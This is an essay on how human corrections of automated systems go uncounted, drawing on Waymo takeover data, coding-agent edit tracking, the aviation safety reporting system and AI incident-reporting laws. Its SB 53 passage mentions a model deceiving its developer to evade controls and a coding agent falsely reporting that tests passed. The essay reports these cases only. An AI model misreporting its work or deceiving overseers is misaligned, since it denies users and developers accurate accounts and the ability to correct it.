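Figures from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, suggest how much the definition of a takeover matters. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles of supervised driving in Arizona in 2019. Waymo counted every takeover, whatever the reason, and simulated what the car would have done without it. The car would have touched something in 29 cases, less than 0.1% of takeovers, so there must have been more than 29,000 takeovers, or over 4,700 per million miles. According to *Safety Case Templates*, the lowest rate any manufacturer reported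 in California that year was 76 per million. The roads were different and the companies may have been too, but much of this sixtyfold gap probably comes from what each count included.

The Waymo figures also suggest that most takeovers prevent nothing serious, although a takeover that doesn't prevent a collision may still prevent a near miss or a traffic offence.

Companies also choose where they test. Suppose two companies have identical cars that need ten takeovers per 1,000 miles downtown and one per 1,000 miles in the suburbs. The company that does 80% of its driving downtown will report 8.2 takeovers per 1,000 miles, and the one that does 20% will report 2.8. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people risk making the same mistake with other AI systems whenever they use monitoring records to rank products that different people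 use for different work.

Ranking companies by takeovers would also reward the wrong behaviour. A company could improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before they step in.

### California's new rule

California adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026 that drop disengagement reports. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV accepted the industry's argument that many takeovers are routine or precautionary and have little to do with safety. The statement describes the old reporting duty as covering any deactivation of the automated mode, which is broader than the old definition, so even the regulator seems to have found it hard to say which deactivations counted.

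California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the automated system from driving reliably. Companies must report monthly, beginning 120 days after the regulations take effect. They must include a failure even if the car came to no harm in a simulation. Cars without a driver have no takeovers to report, so companies must instead report when such a car gets stuck. They must also report mileage and hard braking on faster roads. Hard braking is defined by fixed thresholds for how sharply and how long the car slows, which a computer can apply without anyone judging whether the braking was necessary.

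The new count should contain fewer needless takeovers, but it may also leave out some useful ones. Suppose a test driver brakes because the car is passing too close to a cyclist. The company has to report the takeover if it decides that the car's performance was degraded, but if it decides that the driver was just being careful, the correction is left out of the state's records. Remote assistants, who advise a driverless car when it meets a situation it can't handle, may create a similar gap. If their advice keeps the car moving, there appears to be no stuck car to report.

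Inside a company, recording can be much stricter. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) describes a program at the chipmaker Nvidia that keeps a test car out of automated mode after a takeover until someone completes a survey about the cause. This should catch nearly every takeover, but the survey takes time, and people in a hurry may give whatever answer lets them resume automated driving. A driver who dislikes the survey also has a small reason not to take over for a minor problem.

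### Comparing what an agent wrote with what the user kept

An AI company could keep a similar record by comparing an agent's output with the user's final version. This requires no extra work from users and can catch repairs they never mention.

The simplest ways to make compensation visible are crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion tool that records a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab within ten seconds, and as rejected otherwise. It therefore records a rejection when the programmer stops to answer the phone, and an acceptance even when the programmer goes on to rewrite every word of the suggestion.

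Waiting longer before comparing the two versions would catch the rewriting, but it would also give people more time to change the code for other reasons. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines. The user corrects ten that are wrong, changes ten good ones because a customer wants something different, and overlooks ten more that are wrong. The comparison shows 20 changed lines, which matches the number the agent got wrong, but only ten of the changed lines were wrong.

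Researchers can reach different answers about whether agents' code lasts as long as people's, depending on how they count. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines of code that 215 open-source projects had accepted from agents and people. When every accepted contribution counted equally, people modified the agents' lines later than human-written ones, with a rate of change about 17% lower at any given time.

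Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, then ran 88 versions of such an analysis on code from the same number of projects. For agents that work under a person's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the size of the difference varied but its direction almost never did. For Devin, an agent that works on its own, the result depended on the method. When the analysis treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across projects showed that people changed Devin's code sooner. When it allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, which was no more than chance would produce. One large clean-up can delete thousands of lines, and treating each deletion as a separate judgement on the agent makes the evidence look far stronger than it is.

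The reason for a change is also hard to recover afterwards. Rahman and colleagues compared automatic labels with 618 assigned by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, rules that looked for keywords such as "fix" scored 0.38. AI models scored about 0.7, which is roughly the level of agreement between two people. Only the keyword rules suggested that people changed Devin's code for different reasons than they changed code written by humans.

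These two studies begin when a project accepts the code, so they miss repairs made before that. SWE-chat covers the earlier stage, but Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that its cost figures omit the time users spend coding before or after a session. Users might quietly repair the agent's work during that time.

A company could fill part of this gap by asking users about a small random sample of their edits, for example whether they changed the code because it was wrong. Some users would ignore the question, but asking it once every 50 edits would annoy people much less than a survey after each one. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

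### Reports that protect the person who files them

People can explain a correction better than any comparison of files can, if they are willing. Aviation has tried to make them more willing. An investigation of a 1974 airline crash revealed how little people in aviation were telling one another, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and has received more than 1.5 million reports, according to the flying website Boldmethod.

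FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and anyone else to report actual or potential safety problems. Reports go to NASA rather than the FAA because the FAA makes the rules and can punish pilots who break them. NASA keeps the reporter's identity confidential, except in reports of accidents or crimes.

People who report in time can also escape punishment. If the FAA later finds that they broke a rule, it records the violation but waives the penalty, as the law firm Shackelford explains in *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. According to NASA, the violation must also have been inadvertent, must not involve a crime, an accident or a question about the person's competence, and must be the first on their record in five years.

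The requirement that a violation be inadvertent excludes many workarounds. A submarine captain who secretly disabled an exploder did so on purpose, so similar terms would not have protected him from punishment. The waiver also offers nothing to a mechanic who breaks no rule in getting a badly designed latch to close. Such people can still report in confidence, but they have less to gain than a pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude. The system therefore probably receives more reports of pilots' slips than of defects that people routinely work around.

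For similar reasons, the number of reports cannot be used to measure how often errors occur. AOPA notes that pilots often file to obtain the waiver, so a stricter FAA could lead to more reports without any change in safety. *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Gilbert, 2007) explains that each person must file a separate report to qualify for the waiver, and that NASA welcomes several accounts of one event because they give a fuller picture. One altitude error might therefore produce three reports, from two pilots and a controller, while an identical error might produce none.

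Analysts could try to use capture-recapture to estimate how many events go unreported, but they would have to check each report against another list of events. The confidentiality that persuades people to report makes that matching harder.

These limits matter less if the aim is to discover that a problem exists. A designer can learn what to look for from one clear account of a misleading display, even if nobody knows how often it misleads people. But NASA can only pass on a warning, and someone else has to change the display.

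### Going to see the work

Designers can also visit the people who use their machines. A visit can reveal corrections that operators no longer notice and would never think to report. The barcode researchers found most of the nurses' workarounds this way, because the override logs did not show them.

It is better for visiting designers to arrive before anyone switches the machine on and stay until the operators have put it away. The operating-room monitor, for example, looked fine once technicians had set it up. It also helps to talk to the newest employee, who can still remember what colleagues had to explain because it was not in the manual. In the office with the slow scheduling program, that person would probably mention the morning restart.

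Visits are expensive and work best for common faults. An observer has to watch about 300 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 100 uses, and about 1,500 to have the same chance with one that appears once in 500. People may also follow the official procedure more closely while the manufacturer's engineer is in the room, particularly if their manager is there too.

Software designers can observe operators more easily, through recordings or shared screens, but they may still miss the note stuck to the monitor or the colleague who knows which button to avoid.

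### Testing without the helper

Watching operators shows what they correct, but not always what would have happened if they hadn't. To find that out, designers have to run the machine without the correction.

One way is to have people who have not yet learned the machine use it. This happened by accident at the University of Chicago, where new students kept tripping the Therac-20's fuses. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that medical device manufacturers test with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. With 15 people, a problem that affects one user in ten has a 79% chance of appearing, but one that affects one in 100 has only a 14% chance. Novices can also miss faults that only skilled people trigger, such as the Therac-25 fault triggered by fast typing.

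Designers can also keep the skilled operators but forbid the usual fix. The Patriot's engineers could have left a battery running for 100 hours on a test range and measured how far its predictions drifted. A company that uses an AI model in an automatic process can rerun a sample of old jobs through a copy of the process with retries switched off. An AI developer can run a coding agent with and without its users' standing instructions, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi did on a small scale. These tests take some equipment and computing time, but nobody depends on the results of a copied job.

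Doing the same would be wrong where a failure could hurt someone. A hospital cannot tell a nurse to leave a patient's pump running too fast to see what happens, and a car company cannot ask a test driver to ignore a cyclist. In these cases, designers need a mannequin, a closed track or a simulation, and someone ready to stop the test.

Waymo's simulations are the best-documented example. Each time a test driver took over, the company reran the car's driving software on the same sensor data to calculate where the car would have gone. If its path crossed another road user's, a second model estimated how that person would have reacted. Schwall and colleagues reported 29 simulated contacts and 18 actual ones, including one during a further 65,000 miles without a driver. By this count, test drivers prevented about six in ten of the contacts that would otherwise have occurred.

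The simulations also showed different kinds of collision:

| Kind of contact | Happened | Happened only in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, or the reverse | 14 | 2 |
| Vehicles met at an angle, as at a junction | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

Anyone who read only the record of real contacts would have concluded that the main danger was other drivers hitting the car from behind. A test driver can do little to prevent that but can often prevent a collision at a junction, so the record contained almost no junction collisions. Five of the eight most severe events, in which an airbag would have opened, also happened only in simulation.

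The simulated contacts depend on Waymo's own models of how people brake and swerve. Schwall and colleagues call the results informative but not definitive. If the modeled drivers reacted faster than real ones, the simulation would produce too few collisions. It is also easier to simulate a few seconds of driving than a nurse's shift or a week of work with a coding agent, where one correction can change everything that follows.

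### What the law requires

Companies may adopt these methods voluntarily, but some laws also require them to report malfunctions. The table compares three laws.

| Law | Who must report | Malfunctions without injury |
|---|---|---|
| US medical device reporting rule | Manufacturers and importers, and hospitals in some cases | Manufacturers must report those likely to cause death or serious injury if repeated |
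| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Only if they cause another listed kind of serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | Only certain cases in which a model deceives its developer |

The medical-device rule comes closest to covering silent compensation. Suppose an infusion pump runs too fast and a nurse resets it before it harms the patient. If the fault could kill someone next time, the manufacturer must report it to the FDA within 30 days of learning about it. But the hospital has to report only deaths and serious injuries, so it does not have to tell the manufacturer about the pump. If the nurse says nothing, the manufacturer does not know about the fault, but a call to its helpline would start the 30-day period.

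Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that developed them, to report serious incidents. High-risk systems include those used in hiring or built into medical devices. Serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a doctor notices that an AI system has ranked an urgent patient as routine and moves the patient up the list in time, no serious incident has occurred and Article 73 does not require a report.

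Providers could still learn of the correction through Article 72, which requires them to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their life. A provider could include doctors' changes to the ranking in this data, though the article does not specifically require it. An organisation that uses the system must also warn the provider if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, which a hospital might conclude after enough corrections.

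The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay would not change what counts as a serious incident. Most coding agents are not high-risk systems under the Act, but developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

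SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report "critical safety incidents" to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. Most of the categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The one that doesn't covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 does not require a report when a coding agent tells a programmer that its tests passed and the programmer discovers otherwise and fixes the code, because the agent has misled a user about a routine job.

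Reporting every such repair to regulators would make little sense. These laws are meant to reveal serious danger, and a single agency could not read millions of reports about missing lines of code. But because the laws mostly concern harm, a company could comply fully with all three and still not know how much its users correct.

### Bans, surveillance and unread reports

It is usually safer to allow a workaround, record it, and withdraw it only once a repair has proved itself than to forbid it outright. A ban could expose defects, because operators who cannot correct a fault have to complain about it, and Tucker's experiments suggest that people do come up with more ideas for improvement when workarounds are harder. But the workaround may be the only thing protecting a patient or passenger, and a ban removes that protection immediately, while repairing the defect may take years. A ban can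 also lead operators to hide the practice, as the Navy's orders did with the submarine captains.

A log of corrections also records what people do at work. A programmer whose manager can see how often they rewrite the agent's code may worry about seeming slow or unwilling to use AI, and start making the changes in another program. The log would then show fewer corrections than it did before anyone was watching. One response, as in the ASRS, is to send the information to someone who has no power over the person reporting. A company could let engineers see which faults people correct without showing managers who corrected them. This would make it harder to ask follow-up questions, but the log would be of little use if people avoided it.

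The third objection is that more reports achieve little unless someone acts on them. Lockheed Martin already had about 4,700 open deficiencies on its list for the F-35's logistics software, so one more would probably not have changed much. New reporting duties can also duplicate existing ones. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the state's new reports for self-driving cars overlap with federal ones.

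Designers don't need to collect every correction, because they can learn a lot from a sample. Suppose users make 2,000 corrections a week and engineers have time to investigate 20. If the engineers choose the 20 that drew the angriest complaints, they will learn which faults annoy people most. If they instead choose 20 at random every week, after a year they will have examined about 1,000 and can estimate the share caused by a particular fault to within about three percentage points. A dangerous fault behind one correction in 1,000 might still appear only once or not at all, so operators also need a quick way to report when a problem they fixed could have hurt someone.
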